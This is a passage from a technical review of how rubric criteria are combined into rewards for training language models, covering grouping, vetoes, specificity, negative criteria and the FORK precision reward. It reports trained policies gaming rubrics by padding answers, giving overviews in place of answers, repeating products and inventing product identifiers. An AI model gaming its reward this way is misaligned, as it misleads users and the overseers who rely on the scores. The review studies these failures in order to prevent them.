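| W, short and wrong | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Grouping takes away the point that Y earned for plain language, because Y fails the decision criterion in the same group. X and Y now tie at 0.5, which is also the average across the sampled responses, so both have an advantage of zero and the update favors neither. With the failure clause, Y's score drops to 0 and its advantage to −0.90, while X's advantage rises to +0.30.

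Criteria within a group can no longer compensate for one another, but the groups still can, because their scores are added together. Y ties because it makes up for failing the whole emergency group with a complete list of causes and a reminder. The failure clause fixes this only because it mentions the decision from the other group.

In one ProRubric example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The method turned 32 criteria worth 233 points into four groups: recognizing the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that never recommends urgent care loses the emergency points and probably the communication points, because the communication clause requires a summary of the key safety message. It could still earn the points for the other two groups, which make up 66% of the total.

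Grouping can also lower the scores of good answers. In that example's emergency group, an answer that correctly sends the user to hospital gets none of the 59 points if it does not cover whether the patient may eat or drink.

Extra material can still complete another group of criteria, so ProRubric's answers remained more than three times as long as the base model's. Appropriateness stayed high for longer than when the criteria were summed, at 50.3 after 50 steps, but fell to 35.3 by the end.

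### Prerequisites and vetoes

An answer should earn credit on some criteria only if it meets another one first. Citing evidence well, for example, is worth little if the facts are wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a weighted sum still gives credit for the dependent criterion when the answer fails the prerequisite, even if the grader judges every criterion correctly.

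Their method, GEAR, has a language model mark which criteria depend on which. If an answer fails a prerequisite, the dependent criterion keeps 60% of its value when the dependency is weak, 20% when it is strong, and none when the criterion applies only if the prerequisite is met. In the chest-pain example, if C and D both depended strongly on A, Y would keep 1 of the 5 points for C and D and score 0.2 overall, well below X.

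Lv and colleagues also tested how much of this they could achieve by rewording alone. They wrote each dependency into the text of the criterion and kept the plain sum. This raised the average score across two small models and three benchmarks in medicine, writing and law from 66.5 to 70.2. GEAR with the original wording reached 73.3, so rewording achieved just over half of GEAR's gain. The benchmarks themselves use rubrics, so their scores are closer to measuring coverage than appropriateness, but human raters also preferred GEAR's answers in 72.9% of comparisons that were not ties.

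A strict version, which removed all credit for a criterion with an unmet prerequisite, did worse than the plain sum (64.0 against 66.4 with Qwen2.5-7B). Lv and colleagues attribute this to grader errors, because one wrong "no" on a prerequisite removes credit that the answer deserved. On human-labelled cases, the strict rule preserved 23% of legitimate credit from dependent criteria, while GEAR preserved 65%. Word-for-word grouping is also strict, yet it helped in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The two studies used different graders, groupings and tests, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

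Other researchers use vetoes over the entire reward. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the reward by the verdict on each criterion written to stop reward hacking, so a single violation reduces it to zero, whereas a failure clause removes only one group's points. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives no reward to an answer that fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. The full method beat training on final answers alone by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 image-and-text benchmarks, but it also made several other changes, so the comparison is weak evidence about the veto.

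*AdvancedIF* (2025) tests the strictest rule, in which an answer gets a reward of 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. It trained Llama 4 Maverick, a far larger model than those above, to follow complicated instructions. The model scored 58.1 with the strict reward, 53.6 when the reward was the share of criteria met, and 51.4 without training. The benchmark also counts only answers that meet every criterion, so the strict reward matched the test. An equal mix of the two rewards has a reported average of 55.7, but its three category scores average only 52.8, which is below the 53.6 for the share of criteria met, so the evidence that scores rise steadily with strictness is weak.

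### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

The harm from the weighted sum varies a lot by domain. To compare domains, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a different appropriateness test with the same four criteria everywhere: the answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, includes only useful material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The changes from the 4B base model, on 200 prompts per domain, were as follows:

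| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The researchers' explanation is that an answer can meet many medical criteria just by naming something, while a science criterion may require a derivation, such as working out a threshold energy. Their edits to the base model's answers, made before any training, support this. Performance in science still declined because its rubrics also rewarded relevant material nobody had asked for. They don't know why writing improved.

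The science rubrics also differ from the others in structure. They average 7.5 criteria per question and include negative weights, while the others have 27 to 32 criteria, all with positive weights. Four domains are too few to tell whether the task or the structure of the rubric causes the difference.

The choice of judge also affects whether the science answers appear to have gotten worse. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna picked the base model's in about 90% of the pairs where it chose a winner. The trained answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges weighted those qualities differently. Grouping criteria can lower scores when completeness is the goal. On ResearchQA, a test of broad research questions, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the weighted sum 62.9.

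Science is also where changing only the formula worked least well. Three partial changes each recovered at most 3.2 points: grouping the criteria without rewording them, rating the whole list at once, and rewriting each criterion separately while still adding them up. ProRubric, which both groups and rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5 points on average and at least 5.0 with every seed. The researchers suspect that a list of demanding criteria overloads the grader unless it is turned into a coherent description. So wording matters in science, but improving the criteria one at a time did little. The researchers report no such one-to-one rewrite for medicine, so it is unknown whether better wording alone would have helped there.

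### Missing criteria and compensation together

Regrouping the same words produced an 8.9-point gain in medicine, which suggests that missing criteria aren't the whole explanation. If they were, regrouping should do little, because the rubric would still leave out the same faults. Mahmoud and colleagues suggested testing their explanation with new weights and extra negative criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did change the weights, but this is only a loose test because it mostly gave more weight to critical criteria, not to those that ask for an absence.

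Missing criteria do matter, however. The researchers added one fixed criterion to every medical rubric, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the plain weighted sum, this raised the appropriateness score from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as regrouping did. They don't count the criterion as part of ProRubric, because it covers nearly the same thing as the consensus criteria in the test.

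Ryu and colleagues gained much less from their two catch-all criteria, perhaps partly because of weight. The criterion added here weighed as much as an average ProRubric group, so in a rubric with four groups it made up a fifth of the new total. The base model also failed it in 54% of answers, so it could often distinguish between answers.

Both explanations can be true, because padding raises the reward only when two conditions hold. Some criterion must reward the extra text, which is common when most criteria check that something is present, and no other part of the reward can penalize the harm enough to cancel the gain. Failure clauses address both conditions, since they change how points are combined and name faults that the original criteria left out. No formula for combining points can supply a requirement that the rubric omits, as Lv and colleagues acknowledge about their own method.

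The gains from the two remedies also nearly add up. ProRubric alone gained 10.8 points over the weighted sum and the extra criterion alone gained 8.2, so the combined score would be 45.0 if the gains added up fully. The actual combined score was 43.1. Rating the whole list at once, with the extra criterion included, scored slightly higher at 44.1, still 10 points below the base model.

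## How specific should a criterion be?

Advice to make criteria "specific" can mean several things. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who wants a lightweight laptop for college under $800. The criterion "recommends only laptops under $800" is specific to this request, while "recommends no products that do not exist" would suit any shopping request. "Weighs under 4 pounds" is specific in that it is exact, which leaves the grader less to decide than "is light". A criterion can also be specific in that it covers one detail rather than the whole recommendation.

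These properties vary independently. For instance, the ban on non-existent products is general but fairly exact. The evidence favours criteria fitted to the prompt, as long as the rubric also includes some general ones. It is much less clear about exactness and size.

### Fitted to the prompt or general

Gunjal and colleagues got better results with prompt-specific rubrics than with either no rubric or a single generic list for every prompt. The comparison with the generic list suggests that fitting the criteria to the prompt helped, since the gain over no rubric might have come from having any written criteria at all.

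Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, made a similar comparison with a 32-billion-parameter shopping assistant. They tested it on 200 shopping conversations and averaged three measures of helpfulness. The assistant scored 54.8 when trained on automatically checkable rewards alone, 60.1 with general criteria, and 69.7 with prompt-specific criteria.

The prompt-specific criteria had a cost, however:

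| Reward | Helpfulness | Repeated recommendations | Invented product identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable rewards only | 54.8 | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Prompt-specific criteria | 69.7 | 13.2% | 29.5% |
| Prompt-specific plus five general criteria | 68.8 | 1.6% | 7.7% |

A list of criteria written for one request covers what that shopper needs but tends to leave out faults that could occur in any answer. The policy trained on such lists met some of those needs by repeating products and making up identifiers. Five general criteria aimed at these side effects removed most of them and lowered helpfulness by less than a point.

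General criteria did little on their own, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because the starting model already met them on many prompts. In a separate test, one helpfulness measure hardly changed when general criteria made up 30% of the reward or less. It fell from 68.3 at 30% to 65.9 at 50% and 57.4 at 100%.

The two sets of criteria also covered different subjects, so this was not a pure test of fit.

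### Exact or vague

Vague criteria seem easier to improve on. In the medical run with a strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues found that criterion satisfaction rose by 23.4 percentage points for topic mentions ("discusses treatment options"), 18.1 for lists of items and 12.5 for specific assertions. A policy can learn to mention a topic in almost any answer, and naming it is often enough to earn the points. But it can state a particular fact only if it knows that fact, and GRPO cannot reinforce a fact that never appears in the sampled answers.

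But vague criteria account for little of the total gain in that run, because they carried little weight. Multiplying each gain by the category's share of the weight gives about 0.8 percentage points of reward from topic mentions, 3.2 from lists and 6.2 from specific assertions, out of 13.4 for all presence-based criteria. The run made the answers worse overall, and nearly half of this gain came from the most exact category, so replacing every topic mention with an exact claim would probably not have prevented the harm.

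When a prompt is open-ended, exact criteria can also penalize good answers. Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on ordinary user requests, with rubrics that a language model wrote by comparing a stronger model's answer with one from the model being trained. In a sample of 50 prompts, 67% of the criteria checked for a specific fact or detail. One user asked for a profile-editing web form built with the Angular framework. The criteria required a function called "getErrorMessage" and a particular set of fields, although a good form could have neither.

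During training on these rubrics, reward rose on the training prompts but fell on held-out ones. On the held-out prompts, the model kept to "must not" limits 30 percentage points less often but met criteria about reasoning 91 points more often. Its answers grew by 56%, from about 14,000 to 22,000 characters, and contained 114% more hedging language. If that figure counts hedges per answer, hedging also rose by about 37% per character, so the added length explains only part of the increase. On Arena-Hard, a test that compares answers to difficult prompts, the model scored 68.6, down from 71.0 before rubric training.

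Zhang and colleagues think the model memorised answer patterns particular to the training prompts. This seems unlikely given their settings, because sixty steps with a batch size of 128 would cover a pool of 8,000 prompts about once at most, leaving little chance to memorise answers to individual prompts. The model may instead have learned a general habit of adding detail that might satisfy the rubric. This would also fit the longer answers and the broken limits.

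### Changing the prompt as well as the criteria

Their remedy was QUBRIC, a method that rewrites the prompts so that exact criteria make sense. It collects key points from several strong models' answers, picks one or two, and builds a question to which those points are the answer. For example, "Explain how can I do machine learning trading" became a case about a trader whose model is 95% accurate on historical data but loses money in live trading, and the user asks for the most likely flaw. The criterion requires the answer to identify look-ahead bias, which means that information from the future has leaked into the model's training data. This criterion is as exact as the ones about the web form, but the rewritten question does have the answer it requires.

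Narrowing a prompt without key points can make its criteria useless for training. In one case, a question about safe testosterone levels became a question about the upper limit in a named 2018 guideline, and one criterion required the figure 916 ng/dL. All four sampled answers failed it. None of the six criteria for that prompt distinguished between the answers, so they provided no training signal. With the full method, 10 of 13 criteria distinguished between answers.

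The share of criteria checking specific facts fell from 67% to 38%, while the share checking reasoning steps rose from 6% to 25%. The trained model scored 76.5 on Arena-Hard. The gap between training and held-out reward was 0.07, compared with about 0.3 for the original prompts.

It would be a mistake to credit all of this to the criteria, because several other things changed:

- **Weights.** In the original rubrics, reasoning and "must not" limits had similar weights. In the new ones, content had three times the weight of format.
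- **Length.** Many rewritten prompts asked for a short answer, such as two or three sentences. Answers started at about 3,000 characters and grew to 5,000, which is no smaller an increase in proportion than with the original prompts.
- **Limits.** "Must not" criteria fell from 7.3% of the total to 1.6%, so the model had fewer limits to break.
- **Difficulty.** A filter kept only prompts on which the starting model met 20–50% of the criteria. Removing this filter alone cost 6.8 points on Arena-Hard, nearly as much as the 7.9-point gap between the full method and the original prompts.

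The size of the benefit also depends on the judge. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a newer judge, the gain over the starting model shrank from 5.5 points to 2.6.

### Exact criteria and weak graders

An exact criterion can let a grader check a response without already knowing the answer. Zhang and colleagues contrast "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" with "provides a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands when freezing". A grader can check the first by reading the response, but must know the science to check the second. Ease of checking is separate from whether a criterion requires an assertion or only a mention of a topic. For example, "discusses treatment options" is easy to check but requires little of the policy.

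One study measured how well four graders agreed with a reference grader, using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.72 on criteria that contained the knowledge needed to apply them and 0.61 on criteria that required the grader to supply it. Only 59 of the 5,386 verdicts were on the second kind of criterion, so the difference is uncertain.

Weaker graders might benefit most from specific criteria. Gunjal and colleagues found that small graders came close to much larger ones when they had a rubric, and did worse when they rated the answer without one. Zhang and colleagues also trained the policy with three different graders. It scored 71.9 on Arena-Hard with a 32-billion-parameter grader, 71.2 with a 235-billion-parameter one, and 70.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The smallest grader was evidently good enough for these criteria.

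But neither result shows that exactness matters more for weak graders. The first compares using rubrics with using none, and the second has no run with vague criteria. In the agreement test, the grader that agreed least with the reference gained 0.09 from exact criteria, while the one that agreed most gained 0.16.

An exact criterion also depends more on its author being right. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026), language models searched for evidence about each prompt and then wrote its rubric. One rubric, for a question about preventing strokes, rewarded answers that recommended taking warfarin and a newer anticoagulant at the same time. This conflicts with standard practice, and a grader that followed the criterion would have rewarded dangerous advice. With a vaguer criterion, such as "gives correct advice on anticoagulants", a knowledgeable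 grader could have rejected that advice.

A criterion can also match the user's words but fail to capture what the user wants. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, gives the example of a user who asks for the last three characters of each filename because they want the file extensions. The criterion "returns the last three characters" rewards an answer that fails on ".jpeg" and ".c", and penalizes one that correctly splits the name at the final dot.

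### How many criteria?

Mei and colleagues tested rubric size directly. They trained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model that differed only in how many criteria, and how many headings to group them under, the rubric generator was told to write. The table shows average scores on three search benchmarks and three multiple-choice tests of expert knowledge and reasoning:

| Criteria requested per rubric | Search tasks | Expert reasoning |
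|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| 5–8 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| 15–25 | 45.4 | 68.9 |
| 25–30 | 49.4 | 69.9 |
| 40–50 | 50.6 | 69.0 |

Mei and colleagues conclude that performance on search tasks improves steadily with larger rubrics, while compact ones work better for reasoning. The claim about search is too strong, because rubrics with 15–25 criteria did worse on search than both the smallest rubrics and no rubric training. The largest rubrics beat the smallest by only 1.9 points, which could be noise. Testing another of their models on up to 800 questions per benchmark instead of 400 changed individual scores by as much as 1.6 points, and differences between training runs would add to that.

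The result for reasoning is more convincing, since the smallest rubrics were best on all three tests. The larger rubrics changed the average score by about a point or less. The results for search and reasoning plausibly differ because search tasks reward breadth. ResearchQA, one of the search benchmarks, scores an answer by the share of rubric criteria it meets, whereas a multiple-choice question has one right answer, so extra material earns no credit.

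Mei and colleagues also compared rubrics that differed in specificity. The share of rubrics containing a numerical threshold rose from 4% in the first round of rubric writing to 42% in the second. Some scores dipped, which they attribute to overly specific criteria. But reasoning scores recovered in the third round, when 40% of rubrics still contained a threshold. They also recovered when the same starting model was trained separately on each round's rubrics, so thresholds are unlikely to be the whole cause of the dip.

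### How small should a criterion be?

The larger rubrics in that experiment covered more subjects rather than dividing the same requirements into smaller pieces, which is a separate choice. Standard advice is to make each criterion "atomic", so that it tests one thing. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and Chen, 2026) argues that the right unit is the smallest one that still means something, even if it could be divided further.

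Their example is a prompt that asks for the notes in a C7 chord, which are C, E, G and B-flat. A rubric with one criterion per note would score the answer "C, E, G and B" at 75%. But those notes form a different chord, C major seventh, so the answer is wrong.

In GRPO, that partial credit can train the policy to give the wrong chord. Suppose the policy writes four answers:

| Answer | Reward, one criterion per note | Advantage | Reward, one criterion for the chord | Advantage |
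|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, E, G, B-flat (correct) | 1.00 | +1.15 | 1 | +1.73 |
| C, E, G, B | 0.75 | +0.23 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C, E, G | 0.75 | +0.23 | 0 | −0.58 |
| F, A, C | 0.25 | −1.61 | 0 | −0.58 |

The update makes two wrong answers more likely when each note has its own criterion, but favours only the correct answer when a single criterion covers the chord.

The drawback is that when no sampled answer is correct, the single criterion gives every answer 0 and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. A separate criterion for each note would still give higher rewards to the answers that came closer. This matters a lot on hard tasks. When Surge AI trained a 122-billion-parameter model on long tasks, switching from one pass-or-fail verdict to a reward for each criterion raised the share of tasks that gave any training signal from 16.8% to 82.7%. That signal is useful only if a partly correct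 answer is a step towards a correct one. This is often true in scheduling, where a rota that meets 28 of 30 constraints is nearly usable, but getting three notes out of four right is not much use.

Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 prompts with expert-written rubrics based on this principle. The share of criteria met on held-out prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, and scores on two outside benchmarks rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points. These are large gains from little data, but the experts also followed several other principles, and the team did not train a comparison model on criteria split too finely. The results come from a single training run, and Mehta and colleagues do not identify which of their design decisions caused the improvement.

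The grouping experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to testing how specific a criterion should be. Combining medical criteria into larger all-or-nothing units made the answers more appropriate.

Splitting a requirement can also change its weight by accident. If an author splits one requirement into three criteria and gives each the original weight, the requirement counts three times as much. The near-duplicate criteria in RubricHub's red-foot rubric have much the same effect.

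### What a designer can conclude

The best-supported advice is to write criteria for each prompt and add a few general ones against recurring faults. But the evidence for adding general criteria comes from a single company's shopping tests.

A sensible rule is to require a particular fact only when the prompt calls for it and someone has checked that it is true. This rule rests mostly on examples and on reasoning about graders. None of these training runs varied how specific the criteria were while keeping the prompts, weights and difficulty the same. Zhang and colleagues tried lightly rewording the prompts without changing the scope, and this scored only 67.1 on Arena-Hard, but that doesn't show that rewording criteria is useless.

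There is no good basis yet for recommending a particular number of criteria. A designer deciding whether to split a criterion can ask whether an answer that meets half of it is worth about half as much to the user as one that meets all of it. If it isn't, the parts belong in one criterion.

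## Do negative criteria restrain the model?

A rubric author can write a prohibition as a fault with a negative weight ("recommends antibiotics for a cold", −6) or as its avoidance with a positive weight ("does not recommend antibiotics for a cold", +6), and can also add a general rule to every rubric, such as "contains no unnecessary text". In several training runs, such criteria had little effect as extra terms in a weighted sum but worked much better when they entered the reward in another way.

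### Subtracting points or crediting avoidance

In the example of the wrong drug, a blank answer earned 0 when the formula subtracted penalties and 0.2 when it credited avoidance. That looks like a reward for silence, but in GRPO the difference usually disappears. Let G be the points an answer earns for good content, F the weight of the faults it commits, P the total weight of all good content and N the total weight of all faults:

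subtracting = (G − F) ÷ P

crediting = (G + N − F) ÷ (P + N)

For a given prompt, P and N are the same for every answer, so the second formula only shifts and rescales the first. GRPO removes the shift and the rescaling when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. *MetaRubric* (2026) converts one formula into the other by crediting avoided faults and then subtracting their total weight.

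The exception is a floor. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracts penalties but raises any negative result to 0. Suppose a rubric has 8 points for good content and a 6-point penalty for recommending the wrong drug:

| Answer | Reward, crediting | Reward, subtracting | Advantage, either way | Reward, subtracting with a floor | Advantage with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full content, no wrong drug | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.40 | 1.00 | +1.68 |
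| Full content, wrong drug | 0.57 | 0.25 | +0.20 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Blank | 0.43 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.76 |
| Wrong drug and nothing else | 0.00 | −0.75 | −1.40 | 0.00 | −0.76 |

With the floor, the update discourages the dangerous answer no more than the blank one. The floor matters most on hard prompts, where answers earn few points, so a penalty can subtract little before the score reaches the floor.

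The size of a penalty matters more than its sign convention. Naming a wrong drug usually earns no points, so leaving it out avoids the penalty without losing points. Padding can earn points by meeting other criteria, so a small penalty may not deter it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gave a weight of −1 to each of the 2.6% of criteria that asked for needless tests, but the reweighted rubric did not help. The penalties were probably too small. In RubricHub's red-foot rubric, the average criterion is worth 7.6 points, so meeting one more would offset seven such penalties.

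### What does "met" mean?

For a criterion with a negative weight, "met" usually means that the fault occurred. A grader that takes "met" to mean "good" reverses the incentive. If a grader confuses the two in a share e of its verdicts, the expected gap between a clean answer and a faulty one is:

expected gap = penalty × (1 − 2e)

At 25% confusion, half the penalty remains. At 50% it is gone, and beyond that the fault pays.

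Researchers therefore spell out the meaning in the grader's instructions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tells the grader in one sentence to return "true" when the undesirable behaviour is present. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexRubric*, a benchmark of 649 Chinese legal questions, needed several paragraphs and worked examples. If the criterion is "the expression is verbose" and the answer is concise, the grader must return "false", even though the answer is good.

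*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate prompt for faults. The grader replies only "present" or "not present", which a program converts to 0 or 1 respectively. This seems the safest design because the grader only has to look for the fault, but none of these papers compares the different instructions.

The wording of the criteria can cause the same confusion. Gunjal and colleagues told the model that wrote their medical rubrics to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and to give it a weight of −1 or −2. For the bicarbonate question, the pitfall is that the answer does not mention the risks of correcting the acidosis too quickly. This describes a fault even though it contains "not", so the negative weight is right.

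A published science pitfall criterion has the same weight of −1 but the opposite meaning. It requires the answer *not* to assume that a constant for ionic compounds determines how well boric acid dissolves. An answer that avoids this assumption meets the criterion as worded and therefore loses a point.

For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the numbers with a weight of +0.9 for every pitfall. They said pitfalls were phrased positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation". If a developer applied that weight to the bicarbonate pitfall as published, an answer would earn 0.9 for leaving out the safety warning.

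It is unclear how often such mismatches affected training. The two released collections contain 42,023 pitfalls, which make up 13.1% of the medical criteria and 14.5% of the science criteria, so anyone who reuses them should check that each pitfall's sign matches its wording. Yazdani and colleagues, who trained on the science collection, told their grader to count a pitfall both when a response does the bad thing and when it leaves out what the pitfall requires.

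### Training with and without pitfalls

Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model on rubrics without pitfall criteria. It scored 37.2% on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the same as the model trained on full rubrics. Training on only the Essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the test could detect some changes to the rubric.

One proposed explanation is that a language model has difficulty writing good pitfalls because it must predict which mistakes the policy will make. HealthBench also gives most of its weight to content that should be present, so its overall score may not reflect much of what pitfalls prevent.

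*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) is a counterexample. Its method assigns each verdict to the reasoning step that the verdict concerns, and the researchers tested three kinds of criteria separately. The left column below is calculated from the gains they report over a single rubric reward for the whole answer:

| Criteria used | Accuracy, one reward for the whole answer | Accuracy, credit for each step |
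|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only | 68.5 | 71.4 |
| Pitfalls only | 67.7 | 72.0 |
| Bonuses only | 68.0 | 70.9 |
| All three | 69.0 | 72.5 |

Pitfalls were the least useful kind of criterion when the whole answer got one reward, barely beating the 67.3 that ordinary DAPO training reached, but the most useful when each step got its own credit. The differences between kinds of criteria are small under both schemes, so the exact order may be chance, but pitfalls gained the most from the switch to credit for each step (4.3 points, against 2.9 for each of the other kinds).

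A plausible reason is that a reasoning mistake happens at a particular step. Ordinary GRPO lowers the probability of the whole answer, including its correct steps. Step-wise credit lets the update target the step that went wrong.

### The same two demands in different places

*Eat Your Precision* has the most direct comparison of ways to restrain a policy. Ryu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on RubricHub's medical prompts with different rewards. Win rates below are against the base model, from a judge that did not see the rubric:

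| Reward | Win rate | Length (characters) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 3.1% | 9,195 | 35.7 | 25.5 |
| Coverage plus two general criteria | 4.3% | 8,457 | 37.6 | 27.6 |
| Coverage with heavier absence-based criteria | 8.5% | 9,106 | 36.4 | 24.2 |
| Coverage combined with sentence-by-sentence verdicts | 44.0% | 4,312 | 33.8 | 47.7 |
| Whole answer compared with the base model's | 65.4% | 3,584 | 27.5 | 47.5 |
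| FORK, the full method | 68.0% | 3,533 | 32.5 | 53.2 |

The two general criteria are that "every part is needed, with nothing repeated, padded, tangential" and that "every claim is correct and supported". The sentence-by-sentence reward applies the same two tests to each sentence, and the share of sentences that pass both is a separate score.

The model trained with the two general criteria satisfied fewer of the absence-based criteria already in the rubrics (34.0%) than the model trained on coverage alone (37.2%). Their ratings for factual correctness were nearly the same (3.76 with the extra criteria, 3.77 without), although one of the two criteria dealt only with factual correctness.

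The likely problem is that hardly any answer could meet the criteria. A sample of 40 answers from the base model averaged about 18 sentences each, and FORK's grader judged 51% of the sentences unnecessary. If each sentence independently had a 95% chance of being needed, about 40% of 18-sentence answers would pass. With the 49% chance implied by the grader's judgments, about three in a million would. Real sentences aren't independent, and a lenient grader might overlook some padding, but a criterion that nearly every answer fails can't reward small cuts.

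Raising the weights of existing criteria has a different limit. Ryu and colleagues instructed the grader to choose new weights so that the penalty for a violation would be at least as large as what an answer could gain by adding more content. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that absence-based criteria carry only 8.6% of RubricHub's total weight, and tripling their weights would raise that share to only 22%. Many of these criteria also forbid one particular mistake, so giving them more weight would not penalise padding.

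Sentence-level grading may not fully explain the results, because the reward that used it also gave the two qualities far more influence than two extra lines in a rubric of about 26 criteria would have. The fifth reward in the table, which uses a single verdict on the whole answer, worked almost as well as FORK by win rate, though with less coverage. Its grader compares the policy's answer with the base model's on coverage, correctness and necessity, and gives 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

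The successful rewards all score a slightly padded answer differently from a very padded one, at least some of the time, and coverage can't easily outweigh that difference. A general criterion in a long weighted sum had neither property here.

The general criteria worked better in other tests. When Ryu and colleagues tested the medical models on HealthBench prompts, adding the criteria raised the win rate from 7.1% to 18.5%. In science, where answers were already less padded, the rate rose from 38.6% to 42.5%. Even with the criteria, both models lost more often than they won.

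The ranking of the successful methods is less certain. With different instructions for the judge, the sentence-by-sentence reward won 84.6% of comparisons and FORK won 84.8%, so the 24-point gap in the table shrank to 0.2 points. FORK's higher precision is better evidence that its extra components help.

### How FORK works

FORK combines recall with precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. To measure precision, a language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence each and discards greetings, headings and transitions. The grader then judges whether each remaining unit is necessary and whether it is correct.

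To judge necessity, the grader marks the units that help to meet each criterion the answer meets. The units marked for a criterion share one credit equally, so a unit that meets it alone gets 1, and four units that make the same point get 0.25 each. A unit can get credit from several criteria. The grader then sets a credit threshold for the answer and counts units below it as unnecessary. It is also instructed to strike out later units that repeat earlier ones.

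Suppose a rubric has two criteria and an answer has six sentences, all of them true. Sentence 1 meets the first criterion. Sentences 2 to 5 all make the same point, which meets the second, and sentence 6 contributes to neither. Sentence 6 fails the threshold of 0.25, and the grader removes sentences 3 to 5 as repeats. Two of the six sentences remain, so precision is 1/3. Coverage is 1, and ordinary training would give this answer full marks, but FORK gives it 0.5. The policy can double its reward by deleting the other four sentences.

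The 0.5 comes from the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Its effect on the policy changes as training goes on. With equal weighting (β = 1), the value of a small gain in recall relative to an equal gain in precision is:

relative value = (precision ÷ recall)²

The base model had a precision of 46.6 and a recall of 22.6, so gaining a point of recall would raise its reward about four times as much as gaining a point of precision. For the coverage-trained model, with a precision of 25.5 and a recall of 35.7, a point of recall would raise the reward only half as much as a point of precision. The reward therefore encourages the policy to add content at first, but discourages adding more once padding becomes excessive. These ratios use averages over all prompts, so they are only a rough guide to any single answer.

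A plain average always weights the two scores equally. When Ryu and colleagues tried one, precision was slightly higher than with the harmonic mean (55.3 against 53.2), but recall was much lower (26.2 against 32.5). This suggests that measuring precision sentence by sentence is sufficient to restrain the model, as long as precision has enough influence on the reward. The harmonic mean helps keep the model from leaving out too much.

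To check the necessity verdicts, Ryu and colleagues deleted sentences from the 40 sampled answers, starting with those judged unnecessary. Coverage hardly fell until they had deleted 40% of the sentences. When they had only asked the grader whether each sentence was necessary, without credits, coverage fell steadily from the start.

This check uses the rubric to decide which sentences are necessary, so if a rubric leaves out an important warning, a sentence that gives the warning earns no credit and counts as padding. The results show no clear sign of such harm. FORK's answers got higher ratings than the base model's for completeness (5.73 against 4.83 on the seven-point scale) and safety (6.06 against 5.46). Factual correctness was about the same (4.81 against 4.90), so FORK mostly prevented the damage that coverage training does but did not make the model more accurate.

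A version of FORK with slightly more weight on recall, but no extra weight on any prohibition, also satisfied 42.9% of the rubrics' absence-based criteria, compared with 40.4% for the base model.

### Why did a general rule help elsewhere?

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that in early experiments, the trained models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added one "universal requirement" to every checklist. Under it, the answer must address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, in a style that suits the context.

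The final 7-billion-parameter model improved on all five of the paper's benchmarks. On FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints, the average share of answers that met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. The main experiments include no run without the universal requirement, so its separate contribution is unknown.

If the universal requirement did help, the scoring is a likely reason. The grader scored each answer from 0 to 100 on each requirement, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores. An answer with one stray sentence could therefore outscore one with a page of them, whereas both might fail a yes-or-no check. The universal requirement also had the highest possible weight, 100, in checklists that were often short. One published example, a request to translate a sentence into Spanish, has only two other requirements, so the universal one would make up a third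 of the total.

The researchers also used a different training method, direct preference optimization. It trains on pairs of answers sampled in advance, so the policy had less opportunity to find new ways to earn points. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the overviews had appeared in their earlier experiments with checklist training.

A yes-or-no rule in an ordinary weighted sum can also work, as the fixed criterion about staying in scope did in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The base model met that criterion in 46% of answers. If every answer had that chance of passing, all eight answers in a group would fail less than 1% of the time. If only 1% of answers met a stricter rule, all eight would fail 92% of the time, and the rule would have no effect on those updates.

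When a grader gives only a yes or no, the choice between "stays in scope" and "every part is needed" may matter a great deal. "Every part is needed" is stricter and closer to what a reader wants, but "stays in scope" is more likely to pass some of the policy's current answers and fail others.

Narrow rules can also restrain the model. The five general criteria in the shopping experiment by Zhang and colleagues worked against faults that were common enough to appear in training and easy for a grader to recognise. RIFL likewise adds a fixed set of negative criteria for known failures, but *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that someone has to write them.

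## What happens when the grader reads a criterion loosely or too literally?

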